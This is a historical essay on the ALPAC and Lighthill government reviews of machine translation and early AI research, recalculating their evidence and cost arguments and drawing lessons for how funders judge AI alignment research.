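# How Government Reviews Judged Early AI Research, What They Missed, and What This Means for Funding AI Alignment

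## What an official review of a young research field decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that takes thought when people do it. One of its oldest practical goals is machine translation, which means using computers to translate text from one human language to another. Between 1964 and 1973, public bodies in the United States and Britain each commissioned a review of research of this kind. Both reviews were unfavourable, and historians have blamed them for long losses of funding. Funders now have to make a similar judgement about AI alignment, research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is an immature field whose methods do not yet work reliably and whose researchers have not agreed on how to measure progress.

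The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had funded machine translation for about a decade when, in October 1963, the NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee on behalf of all three. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), advised the agencies to support the computer-based study of language as a science and to spend money on practical translation only for modest, near-term improvements, because the committee saw no useful machine translation coming.

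In Britain, the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science, requested the review. By September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, was writing to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting, and finished in July 1972. The SRC printed the survey the next year with replies from other scientists, and historians now call it the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill approved of AI work closely tied to industrial automation or to the study of the brain, and rejected the general research in between.

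Neither review formally decided anything. ALPAC advised agencies that kept control of their budgets, and Lighthill made no costed recommendations, leaving individual projects to the SRC's usual committees. In practice, much depended on how readers understood the reviews. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, feared that ALPAC's report, read alone, might end support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as well as machine translation. In July 1966 he sent the Academy's president a letter with Pierce's estimate that computational linguistics deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year. ALPAC recommended paying for experiments in translation, with or without machines, as part of linguistics, but Nelson (1967) told readers of *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research.

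### Why an agency reviews a whole field

In both countries much of the money reached researchers one proposal at a time. A university group or a company proposed a project, specialists judged it, and the agency paid for a limited period before the group applied again. Translation researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won nine NSF grants between October 1954 and January 1964, beginning with $18,700 and reaching $225,000 in 1962. The American armed services funded research from their own budgets. Of the $19.8 million that ALPAC traced, the Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. ALPAC called this a best estimate because each sponsor had used its own definition of translation research.

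Such a system is good at finding the best proposals, but it gives nobody an occasion to ask whether the proposals as a group deserve the money. That becomes a problem when a subject grows quickly or falls between departments, and British AI did both. AI concerned both the SRC's Computing Science Committee and its Biological Sciences Committee, which answered to different boards. Lighthill wrote that the council needed a general view of its own because of the number of applications and the variety of disciplines behind them. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, notes that the two main AI centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also pressing for money to buy expensive American computers.

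Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964) that governments would soon have to choose among fields as different as oceanography and high-energy physics. He proposed internal criteria, which assess whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, and external criteria, which assess its worth to other sciences, technology and society. He gave the external criteria more weight, according to *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a reader's notes on the essays.

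Specialists can apply the internal criteria, but they have a stake in the answer. The physicist Allan Bromley chaired one of the National Academy's surveys of physics and later became science adviser to President George H. W. Bush. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (2003), he recalls that such surveys were less help in the White House than he had hoped, because enthusiasts had written them and made everything sound as if it deserved more money. An agency that wants a more critical review can appoint outsiders, but they know less about the field. ALPAC included both specialists and outsiders. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of the RAND Corporation had worked on machine translation, while Pierce's own field was communications engineering. The SRC chose Lighthill, who described himself as a lay person, but this did not guarantee independence. The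 historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers and shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC gave the review a preliminary steer.

A review of this kind usually ends up judging a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that rests on a shared bet about what will work. Knowing what the programs did makes it easier to see what the bets were in 1966 and 1972.

### How the programs worked

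A translation program of the 1950s was essentially a bilingual dictionary with some rules attached. The earliest ones, as Hutchins (1981) describes them, looked up each word in turn and printed its equivalents in the original order. If a word had several possible translations, the program printed them all. The results were poor, so researchers added rules for rearranging the words, which required the program to work out some of the sentence's grammar first. Programmers usually wrote each program to translate one particular language into another. *Machine Translation*, a short history of the subject, describes this "direct" design as the first basic strategy, in which the program analyses a Russian sentence only as far as it must to produce an English one.

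In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a translation program with 250 Russian words and six grammar rules, using sentences the team had carefully selected. According to Hutchins (2014), the demonstration impressed people enough to bring in massive funding and start projects around the world.

Machine translation programs struggled with ordinary text. ALPAC printed the output of four programs for one Russian article on space biology. In a list of seeds, two programs translated *luk* as "onion/bow" because the Russian word can mean either, and the other two left it in Russian. The US Air Force's program produced "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues" because the Russian words for "cells" and "tissues" can also mean "cages" and "fabrics". Human readers resolve such ambiguities without noticing because they know what the article is about.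 The programs had no such knowledge, so the organisations that used them relied on post-editing, in which a human translator corrects the machine's translation.

Many of the AI programs that Lighthill surveyed in 1972 worked by search. The programmer describes a problem as a set of states and the permitted moves between them, and the program looks for a route from the starting state to the goal. In chess, the states are positions on the board. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. This multiplication of possibilities with each added step or item is called the combinatorial explosion. At 30 moves per position, a computer 30 times as fast can search only one move further in the same time.

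Programmers got round this with heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most possibilities, usually without guaranteeing the best answer. A chess program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a formula. Its programmers had weighted the formula by the features that good players care about. According to Lighthill, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs. A program by Terry Winograd at MIT could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands, answered questions and asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. It could interpret the sentences because Winograd had given it detailed knowledge of that small world.

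In both kinds of program, people supplied the knowledge by hand. A reviewer who asked what more research would bring was therefore largely asking how much programs could do with hand-written knowledge. Lighthill did consider programs that learn from examples, but for speech recognition he thought them feasible only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

### Present quality, need and prospects

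A review can ask how good a field's results are now, how much people need them, and what more research would yield. To judge the present quality of machine translation, for example, reviewers can give readers machine and human translations and compare how well they do with each. To judge need, reviewers can look at prices and count unemployed translators and unmet requests. They have to forecast what future research would yield, because there is nothing yet to measure. Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, told Pierce that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that the basic knowledge for it was missing and it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would obtain it.

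The first answer does not settle the third. Bad output is a good reason not to buy a translation program today, but a much weaker reason not to pay for research, since a field whose products already worked well would need less of it. What poor results imply depends on the other two answers, and Pierce recognized this. *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (Pierce, 1965), the draft he sent to the committee's members in May 1965, describes the state of machine translation and then the demand for translation. Between the two, Pierce remarks that the committee's attitude might be different if there were a pressing need, and that it had found none. The published report keeps this remark and the two grounds on which the committee thought an agency could justify support. One was research in a challenging field that bore on the agency's mission. The other was development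 with a clear promise of early savings, better performance or meeting an operational need. Most of the money for machine translation had been granted on the second ground, so the case for funding depended heavily on need.

Lighthill, by contrast, granted that there were great economic incentives for machine translation and speech recognition, but he doubted their prospects. He based his doubts mainly on the record, taking twenty-five years of disappointment as a guide to the next twenty-five. Such extrapolation is often the best a reviewer can do, but in a young field it can mislead in either direction. The sponsors who rushed into machine translation after 1954 were also extrapolating, from a demonstration with a vocabulary of 250 words.

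Bromley later proposed scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions, such as its potential to affect other sciences, and adding up the scores. The total is convenient for a budget office, but it hides which answers produced the verdict, which anyone checking the verdict later would need to know.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

A funder can be wrong by funding work that then fails (wrongful support) or by rejecting work that would have succeeded (wrongful rejection). Wrongful support leaves evidence. By 1966 the American government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, and anyone could ask what the money had produced. After a wrongful rejection, only the application remains on file. The researchers move to other subjects, and the lack of results looks like proof that the reviewer was right.

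A wrongful rejection usually comes to light only when somebody else funds the work anyway. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, gave an example from his public debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London in 1973. McCarthy had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, one of the leading experts on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. Other researchers carried on and, according to McCarthy (1990), made considerable advances. This is an opponent's account, written seventeen years later (it dates the debate to 1974), and the BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast. If it is accurate, Lighthill misjudged the prospects of his own subject.

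None of this means that funders should simply reject fewer proposals. Supporters of a hopeless idea can always claim that it would have succeeded with more money, and no one can prove them wrong. When a budget is fixed, funding a project that fails also means turning down another applicant whose work might have succeeded, a loss that funders may never see.

### What would have happened otherwise

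We can call a past rejection wrongful only if we know what the work would have produced with the money. We know what happened to machine translation after 1966 and to British AI after 1973, but not what would have happened without the reviews. Comparing the years before and after each review is a poor substitute.

Funding for machine translation may already have been falling before ALPAC published its report. The Air Force spent $2,045,000 on machine translation research in fiscal year 1964 and $680,000 in 1965, a drop of two-thirds. Perhaps 1964 was an exceptional year, since the figures for 1962 and 1963 were close to $600,000. Or perhaps officials were holding back until the committee reported, in which case the review affected funding before it was published. The totals don't show which explanation is right. Bromley also recalls that federal spending on science was growing by about 20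 percent a year in the mid-1960s and that this growth ended abruptly by the end of the decade, so translation researchers might have struggled for funding anyway.

Even people who know the record well disagree about what followed these reviews. Hutchins wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but in *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) he put it at more than a decade. In Britain, Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly after Lighthill's survey, but Lighthill told the SRC's successor body in November 1982 that the changes that followed the survey had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

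To judge the effect of a funding cut, it is better to compare the field with its counterpart in countries that did not cut funding, or with a neighbouring field that kept its funding, than to compare it before and after the cut. Ideas and people still move between countries and fields, which blurs the contrast. A review's forecasts are easier to check when they reach beyond the funder's own territory. Lighthill's forecasts were about AI worldwide, so the SRC could not make them come true by cutting grants in Britain.

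| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1954 | Georgetown University and IBM demonstrate Russian–English machine translation on selected sentences |
| April 1964 | ALPAC holds its first meeting |
| 1966 | The National Academy of Sciences publishes ALPAC's report |
| July 1972 | Lighthill completes his survey of AI for the SRC |
| 1973 | The SRC publishes the survey with replies; Lighthill debates three AI researchers for BBC television |
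| 1982 | New reviews of British AI lead to fresh public money through the Alvey programme, a national scheme for computing research |
| 1990 | IBM researchers publish a translation method that learns from texts and their existing translations |
| 2016 | Google begins to move its translation service to neural networks, which learn from examples |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a general-purpose program that also translates |
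| 2026 | Governments, companies and private donors fund alignment research, with no agreed measure of its progress |

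## The American review of machine translation, 1964 to 1966

The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF had set up a Joint Automatic Language Processing Group to coordinate their translation research. Its members asked for a committee of scientists to give technical help and an independent view. Frederick Seitz, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned the new committee that people held strong and often conflicting opinions about the promise of machine translation.

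Seven people served on ALPAC. Besides Pierce, they included John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, and Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Charles Hockett, a linguist at Cornell, resigned in December 1964, and Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago, joined two months later. According to Hutchins, Hays and Oettinger, the two former translation researchers, had stopped that work after becoming disillusioned with its progress. The committee heard seventeen witnesses, including people who were still building translation programs, in four sessions beginning in June 1964. Translators and managers of translation services dominated the autumn session, and most of the program builders spoke at the last one, in March 1965.

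### The standard the committee applied

ALPAC accepted two grounds for public support, intellectual challenge and early practical benefit. It judged machine translation on practical benefit because the sponsors had mostly been paying for practical results. This was reasonable, but it set a demanding standard, since a program that might become useful in twenty years would fail however good its research was.

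ALPAC thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", but denied that any foreseeable improvement in practical translation could be the reason for doing so. Hutchins therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the committee rejected the intellectual ground for continuing the research. Hutchins makes a stronger criticism of the review's scope, which covered the needs of American scientists and government agencies, chiefly for Russian documents, and ignored commerce and other languages.

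The committee also defined machine translation strictly. It wrote that the term presumably meant going by algorithm from machine-readable text to useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. This definition excluded post-edited output, so ALPAC could state that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect.

The review's evidence was that everyone who tried to produce usable machine translations needed editors. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to deliver useful output in 1962 and had to post-edit it. The post-edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which was putting about 103,000 Russian words a day through its computer in the summer of 1964, also post-edited. Gilbert King of the Itek Corporation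 said that his company's planned translation service would do the same. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of the Bunker-Ramo Corporation said they would not advise their companies to start such a service.

A translation program whose output needs editing can still be worth having if editing is quicker than translating, or if readers can manage with the unedited output. ALPAC used four studies to test these two conditions. It separately compared costs and checked whether the country was short of translators.

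### Rating sentences one at a time

The most careful study was by a member of the committee. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, used ALPAC's money to develop a reliable way of measuring translation quality. The study used six English versions of a Soviet book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. One was a published human translation, supposedly a careful one. Translators had produced two others quickly, apparently by dictation, and three computer programs had produced the rest.

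Carroll drew 144 sentences at random from four passages and recruited 36 raters. Half were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, and half were good readers of Russian. Each rater saw each sentence in only one of its six versions, in random order, and scored its intelligibility from 1 to 9. The rater then saw the sentence again beside the Russian original or, for the students, a specially prepared English translation, and scored how much this comparison text added to what the translation being rated had conveyed. A high score meant that the translation had lost or distorted the meaning, so the scale measured accuracy indirectly. Raters also timed themselves with stopwatches.

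The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The Russian readers' scores were slightly higher on average. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea only after considerable study, but would then be fairly confident of having understood it. Every human translation scored higher than every machine translation by a statistically significant margin, and machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate.

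Scores for individual human and machine translations overlapped more than the averages suggest. One Russian sentence in the sample states that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation, "each machine is far from being called an automaton", was fluent but wrong. The students scored it 8.33 for intelligibility, then scored the accurate version 5.67 for how much it added. One program's translation, "However far not each machine is called an automatic device", scored only 7.00 for intelligibility, but the accurate version added much less to it, scoring 2.33.

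Carroll's method probably exaggerated the gap between human and machine translation. *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (Pfafflin, 1965) reports an earlier experiment at Bell Telephone Laboratories, Pierce's employer, in which engineers rated translated sentences as clear, unclear or meaningless. When the sentences stood in their paragraphs and each engineer saw only one kind of translation, the engineers judged human sentences clear 79 percent of the time and machine sentences 68 percent of the time. When the sentences stood alone, in random order, with both kinds mixed together, as they were for Carroll's raters, the figures were 91 and 39 percent.

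Carroll mixed good and bad sentences to give all raters a similar standard of comparison, and thought that each sentence of a translation should at least convey its core meaning on its own. Pfafflin also used a different program and only a few raters for the paragraphs. The six translations would probably rank in the same order under a different method, but someone reading a whole article would have found the machine's sentences easier to understand than Carroll's raters did.

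### Reading for information

ALPAC also cited a preliminary report on an Air Force-funded study at the American Institutes for Research. Orr and Small (1967) published the final results in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, after the committee had finished. They gave graduate students English translations of complete Russian journal articles, with multiple-choice questions between the pages. Each student read about a third of the material in human translation, a third in raw output from the Air Force's program and a third in post-edited output, and could look back at the text while answering. The table gives the share of questions they answered correctly and the extra time they needed with raw output.

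| Field | Students | Human translation | Post-edited output | Raw output | Extra time with raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 120 | 83.6% | 81.0% | 75.6% | 27% |
| Earth sciences | 144 | 79.5% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 26% |
| Electrical engineering | 120 | 63.0% | 60.6% | 52.2% | 15% |

ALPAC reported that physics readers using raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower, and had "a comprehension level 29 percent lower". The last figure matches the fall in correct answers per ten minutes, which combines the losses in accuracy and speed (0.90 × 0.79 = 0.71). It does not mean that readers understood 29 percent less, since their share of correct answers fell by eight percentage points.

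Orr and Small had experts correct the human translations and then wrote the questions from them, which favoured the human versions. Typing errors in the Russian input also spoiled some of the raw output, especially in electrical engineering. But a student who guesses gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so the unadjusted percentages understate the loss. On the part of the score above 25 percent, physics readers lost about 14 percent with raw output and electrical engineers about 28 percent.

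Orr and Small called the raw output "surprisingly good" and suggested that training readers to use it might be cheaper than post-editing. ALPAC, which had only the preliminary figures, wrote that raw output was mostly decipherable but sometimes misleading or wrong, and that it made "slow and painful reading". The two judgements are compatible, because readers could get most of the information but had to work harder for it.

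Pfafflin had already found much the same with engineers at Bell Laboratories. Without a text, they answered an average of 14.6 of 41 questions correctly. After reading, and without looking back, they answered 32.7 from human translations and 28.4 from machine translations. When another group could look back at the text, the scores were 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Of the readers who gave an opinion on the machine translations, 86 percent said they were adequate for deciding whether to request a better translation, and 4 percent called them useless. ALPAC thus had evidence of a modest practical use for raw output. In the report's appendix on the rating experiment, Carroll cited Pfafflin's paper as an example of methods that were too laborious, arbitrary or unreliable for general adoption, but gave none of its results.

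### Correcting the machine

To test post-editing, ALPAC sent packets to translators and language teachers, and 23 replied. Each translated a 1,135-word excerpt from *Machine and Thought*, corrected a program's translation of another excerpt of 765 words, and recorded their own times. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. In the main text of its report, ALPAC noted with surprise that translators would still accept lower pay per word for post-editing.

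Post-editing slowed the fastest translators and sped up the slowest, which the averages do not show. The four fastest translated 16.3 words a minute but post-edited only 10.4, a loss of more than a third. The four slowest went from 5.3 to 8.5, a gain of about 60 percent. ALPAC printed this gain as 37 percent, apparently because it divided the increase by the post-editing speed instead of the original translating speed. Of the 23 translators, twelve worked faster when post-editing and eleven worked slower. Eight found post-editing harder than translation and eight found it easier.

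A separate study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little helps explain why the work was tedious. Nearly 19 percent of the corrections to the Air Force's output added a missing "the" or "a", words that Russian does not have, and about 13 percent changed the word order.

In its appendix on the trial, ALPAC sensibly concluded that post-editing would probably waste a skilled translator's time and was more likely to help a slow one. In the main text, it quoted at length the translator R. T. Beyer, who had found editing a machine translation at least as slow as starting afresh. Hutchins objects that ALPAC emphasised the negative side of an inconclusive study. The trial was weak evidence either way, because everyone translated the same excerpt and post-edited the same second excerpt, so any difference in difficulty between the two would have biased the comparison.

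### Ten documents and seven editors

ALPAC also tested how well finished translations read. It took five recent translations from the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that contracted human translators, and five from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. After removing anything that identified the source, it sent them to the owner of a translation agency and six science editors from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who each ranked the ten from best to worst as scientific writing. In the main text, ALPAC reported that the Research Service's translations were better than the Air Force's "machine-aided" ones, and wondered why the Air Force paid more for inferior work.

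This comparison cannot support so firm a verdict. The translations came from ten different documents, on subjects ranging from brucellosis to Soviet building materials, so a badly written original could have made its translation read worse. The editors were told to judge only the quality of the writing, and none of them checked accuracy against the Russian. One of the Air Force's five translations was an unedited draft by a human translator, and six of the seven editors ranked it last, which worsened the Air Force's total.

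ALPAC stated its verdict in the main text but reported its statistical test of the difference only in an appendix. If the two sources were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance with a probability between 0.096 and 0.15. Researchers usually require a probability below 0.05, and ALPAC conceded that it could not confidently rule out that the two sets were equal. Repeating the test without the human draft, on the other nine documents, gives a probability between 0.19 and 0.29. The test does not show that the sources were equal either, because a test this small could have detected only a very large difference.

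### The comparison with 1954

All four studies measured what translation programs could do at the time. To suggest how the field had developed, ALPAC followed the four programs' translations of the article on space biology with eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal" and "They prepare ammonite". The committee told readers they would find the comparison instructive, because the older sentences were more readable. A casual reader could conclude that ten years of research had made the programs worse.

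Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw in ALPAC's method. The 1954 program was built to translate a restricted set of chosen sentences. The four later programs had to translate a general scientific article, and nobody had updated their dictionaries for it. Two of the four were still experimental prototypes, which ALPAC did not mention.

ALPAC labeled the 1954 sentences as simple or selected text and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison is a fair warning about demonstrations, but it can't measure progress because the old and new programs never translated the same text. The 1954 program had a vocabulary of 250 words and could not have translated the biology article.

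Carroll's experiment offered a better clue to whether machine translation was improving. Carroll described the program that scored 4.73 as an early attempt. The other two scored 0.8 and 1.0 points higher, and both differences were statistically significant. Three programs do not establish a trend, but the scores suggested some improvement, and ALPAC did not mention this when it discussed the state of the field.

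ALPAC based its forecast largely on Victor Yngve's view that no one could say when fully automatic translation would come. Yngve had also written in 1964 that the work had reached a "semantic barrier", because a program could not translate adequately until it could understand the text. The committee thought sudden success was possible but very unlikely.

### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC's recommendations fill a single page and cover two areas of spending. The first was computational linguistics, which ALPAC wanted agencies to support as a science, without judging it by any immediate or foreseeable contribution to practical translation. This area included research on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), sentence generation, meaning and statistics, as well as experiments in translation, with or without machines. ALPAC wanted people competent in modern linguistics to judge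 the proposals on scientific merit.

ALPAC believed that machine translation research had already proved valuable to linguistics. Ten years earlier, it wrote, most linguists had thought ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous. When researchers programmed computers to find every analysis that a reasonable grammar allowed, many sentences turned out to have several. ALPAC called the effect on linguistics the most important result of work on machine translation, and doubted that the recent revolution in linguistics would have gone so far without it. Hutchins thinks linguists would now dispute this. He also thinks the research cost less than ALPAC's figure of $20 million, which included work with little connection to translation and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He estimates that American research on machine translation cost closer to $12 to 13 million.

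The other area was the improvement of translation itself, for which ALPAC listed nine subjects:

- practical ways to evaluate translations
- ways to speed up human translation
- the quality and cost of different sources of translation
- how people use translations, to avoid producing ones that nobody reads
- the causes of delays and ways to remove them
- the relative speed and cost of different kinds of machine-aided translation
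- the adaptation of existing mechanised editing and production methods
- the translation process as a whole
- better reference works for translators, including glossaries that already existed for use by machine translation programs

The committee said it could not judge how much agencies should spend each year on research to improve translation, but that they should spend the money "hardheadedly" on realistic and fairly short-range goals.

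ALPAC was enthusiastic about practical aids for translators partly because of work at two European offices. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the difficult terms in a text, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms in order of appearance. In a trial, translators using ordinary dictionaries took on average 66 percent longer than those using the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors. In Luxembourg, the European Coal and Steel Community's computer compared a translator's sentence with those it had stored and printed the most similar ones, so the translator could see the terms in context.

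The Mannheim result was striking, but it came from only four translators, whereas ALPAC's trial of post-editing had 23. ALPAC wrote that machine-aided translation needed good engineering above all. It treated the glossaries, but not raw machine output, as a promising technology that needed development, although Pfafflin's readers had found a use for the raw output.

### Pierce's added statement

ALPAC's recommendations included no figure for the support of computational linguistics. Pierce had submitted the report in August 1965, and the Academy's science policy committee, under Harvey Brooks, reviewed it in March 1966. The committee asked Pierce to state separately what computational linguistics needed, so that the report would not end support for that field as well as for machine translation.

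Much of Pierce's statement repeats the report's case for linguistics, including a comparison with particle physics, which needed far more expensive equipment, but the funding estimate is new. Pierce estimated that one institution could work on a reasonably large scale for $600,000 or $700,000 a year, and that four or five such centres would be justified. That comes to between $2.4 million and $3.5 million, and Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million. He named the NSF as the most reasonable source and excluded work aimed at immediate practical applications.

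Pierce was asking the NSF to spend roughly twice as much on computational linguistics as it had just awarded for translation. The NSF grants dated 1964 in ALPAC's list of support for translation research total about $1.5 million.

Pierce justified the scale by arguing that small experiments and "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive, and that researchers could meet the real problems only with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. Hutchins takes this as an allusion to machine translation, where the 1954 demonstration was the obvious example. Developers of translation programs had equal reason to say that they needed larger dictionaries and more text.

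The report, which the Academy published in November 1966, opened with the letter in which Brooks had forwarded the statement. Brooks understood that ALPAC's members endorsed the request, and he asked that the NSF see it. He added that his own committee had not weighed the request against the foundation's other programmes, so it reached the NSF with no indication of its priority.

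## The committee's cost formula and its measure of need, recalculated

ALPAC's case against machine translation also rested on cost. The committee thought raw machine output was "unkind to readers" and that only a compelling economic argument could justify it. In the report's ninth appendix, it compared the money an agency saves by not paying a translator with the extra time its staff spend reading the machine's English.

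### The saving per thousand words

The committee's formula is S = CH − CM − W × N × (TM − TH).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Saving from raw machine output, per 1,000 words | calculated | |
| CH | Cost of human translation, per 1,000 words | $21.60 | The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and 1,000 Russian words make about 1,350 English ones |
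| CM | Cost of machine translation, per 1,000 words | $7.63 | $4.09 for typing in the Russian, $3.21 for the computer, $0.33 for typing the output |
| W | Cost of a reader's time, per hour | $10 | A salary of $12,000 a year plus a third for benefits |
| N | Number of people who read the translation | varies | |
| TH | Hours to read 1,000 words of human translation | 0.08 | 200 words a minute |
| TM | Hours to read 1,000 words of raw machine output | 0.16 | Twice as long |

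With these values, S = 13.97 − 0.80N. For every 1,000 words, the agency saves $13.97 on translation and loses 80 cents per reader, because each reader spends an extra 0.08 hours at $10 an hour. It saves 37 cents with 17 readers and loses 43 cents with 18. The committee believed most translations had far more readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its documents, and Arthur D. Little estimated that an average document would interest 615 people in Air Force research.

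ALPAC printed some of the results wrongly. By its formula, the loss should be $50.03 for 80 readers, not $40.13; $126.03 for 175 readers, not $127.03; and $478.03 for 615 readers, not $478.13. The corrected figures are all still losses.

Two mistakes in the inputs matter more. A salary of $12,000 spread over 220 working days is $54.55 a day, but the committee wrote $60, so a reader's hour should cost about $9.09. The committee also used costs per 1,000 Russian words but reading times per 1,000 English words. The first mistake favoured human translation and the second favoured the machine. Correcting both lowers the break-even point from 17 readers to 14.

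### How long the machine's English takes to read

The doubled reading time is the weakest input. It comes from Carroll's rating experiment, and the time people take to read and score isolated sentences is a poor guide to how long an engineer needs to read a whole article.

ALPAC's main text cited a better guide, the reading study in which physics students were 21 percent slower with raw output. The committee did not explain why it left this figure out of the formula. Perhaps the appendix was already written, since the study's preliminary report is dated seven weeks before the committee submitted its own report.

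"21 percent slower" could mean that reading time rises by 21 percent, which puts the break-even point at 83 readers, or that reading speed falls by 21 percent, which puts it at 66. The final results of Orr and Small show that the figure refers to speed, since the physics students took 27 percent more time. The table gives the break-even number of readers under different assumptions, first with the committee's other inputs and then with its two mistakes corrected.

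| Assumption | Committee's inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output takes twice as long to read | 17 | 14 |
| The same, and the computer costs nothing | 21 | 17 |
| The same, and the typing costs nothing either | 27 | 22 |
| Raw output takes 27 percent longer (physics) | 64 | 52 |
| Raw output takes 26 percent longer (earth sciences) | 66 | 54 |
| Raw output takes 15 percent longer (electrical engineering) | 117 | 95 |

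The last three rows make machine translation look better than it was, because the students also understood less and the formula does not account for comprehension. One rough correction is to compare the time students needed for each correct answer, which was 37 to 48 percent longer with raw output. With the committee's other inputs, the break-even point is then between 37 and 47 readers. Even this may favor machine translation too much, since readers who do not notice an error will not spend more time on it.

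### How many people read a translation

The committee also calculated that an agency using raw output for all its translation would lose $1,257,597 a year. It assumed an imaginary agency that translates 11 million Russian words a year and applied the loss at 175 readers to 90 percent of those words.

But the imaginary agency has only 50 analysts who need translations, and each reads 1,000 words a day for 220 days. Together they read 11 million words a year, which is the agency's entire volume, so each text has one reader. For 175 people to read nine-tenths of the material at that pace, the agency would need 7,875 analysts. With one reader per text, the formula gives a saving of about $145,000 a year from using raw output instead of human translations, which would have cost $237,600.

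Readers elsewhere could make up the difference, but 175 copies do not guarantee 175 readers, and ALPAC itself worried about translations that nobody read. Unread copies take up no reading time, so the economic case for raw output is stronger when more copies go unread.

The number of readers matters just as much for the committee's preferred alternative, teaching the analysts Russian. According to the studies it cited, a scientist can learn to read papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. At $10 an hour, the time of 50 analysts would cost at most $100,000, before tuition. This is good value if each analyst reads texts that nobody else wants. But if 175 people share a translation, the cost per reader is 12 cents per 1,000 words, and teaching them all Russian would be a waste. The committee therefore assumed few readers when it recommended learning Russian and many when it rejected raw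 output. It also counted translation as free for analysts who knew Russian, with no allowance for slower reading in a foreign language.

### Quality and the price of computing

With 175 readers and the committee's inputs, raw machine output saves money only if it takes at most about 10 percent longer to read than a human translation. Even if the machine output were free, the limit would be only about 15 percent. Yngve had told Pierce that fully automatic translation, if it proved possible, would become economical because computers were improving so fast. That is plausible for output that people can read as easily as a human translation, but cheaper computing could not have made the output of 1965 economical for documents with hundreds of readers.

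The verdict on widely read documents therefore depended on the quality of the machine output. ALPAC did not ask how much the output had to improve or which of its faults a better program could remove, though a research sponsor would have wanted to know both and the committee had some of the evidence. In Arthur D. Little's count of corrections to the Air Force's output, missing words accounted for 35 percent, wrong words for 26 percent, and places where the program had printed two alternatives for 12 percent, but nobody had measured how much each kind of fault slowed readers down.

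Orr and Small later blamed many failures on faults that looked correctable. In the electrical engineering articles, they found 432 cases in which the program left a word or phrase in Russian because a typist had misspelled it. They expected comprehension to rise significantly if typists and dictionary makers removed such errors. Even without these results, the committee could have used its formula to set a target, such as output that takes no more than 10 percent longer to read.

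### Translators to spare

The committee's other main argument was that the country already had enough translation. Federal agencies spent about $13 million a year on it, including $5.3 million on their own translators and $3.6 million on commercial agencies. The committee called this a rough estimate, and the figures come from three different fiscal years. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract, used about 300 of them in an average month and could have doubled its output immediately. In Washington, the US Employment Service had 523 registered translators and no requests for a full-time translator. Some translators accepted $6 or less per 1,000 words.

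ALPAC was right that there was no shortage of translators at 1964 prices. But its total of present spending left out people who went without translations because of the cost, so it does not show how much translation people would have wanted at a much lower price. An average document had about 8,000 Russian words, so on the committee's figures a human translation cost about $173 and raw machine output about $61. A scientist unwilling to spend $173 on an article known only by its title might well spend $61 to find out whether it was useful. Most of the engineers who gave Pfafflin an opinion had thought raw output adequate for that purpose.

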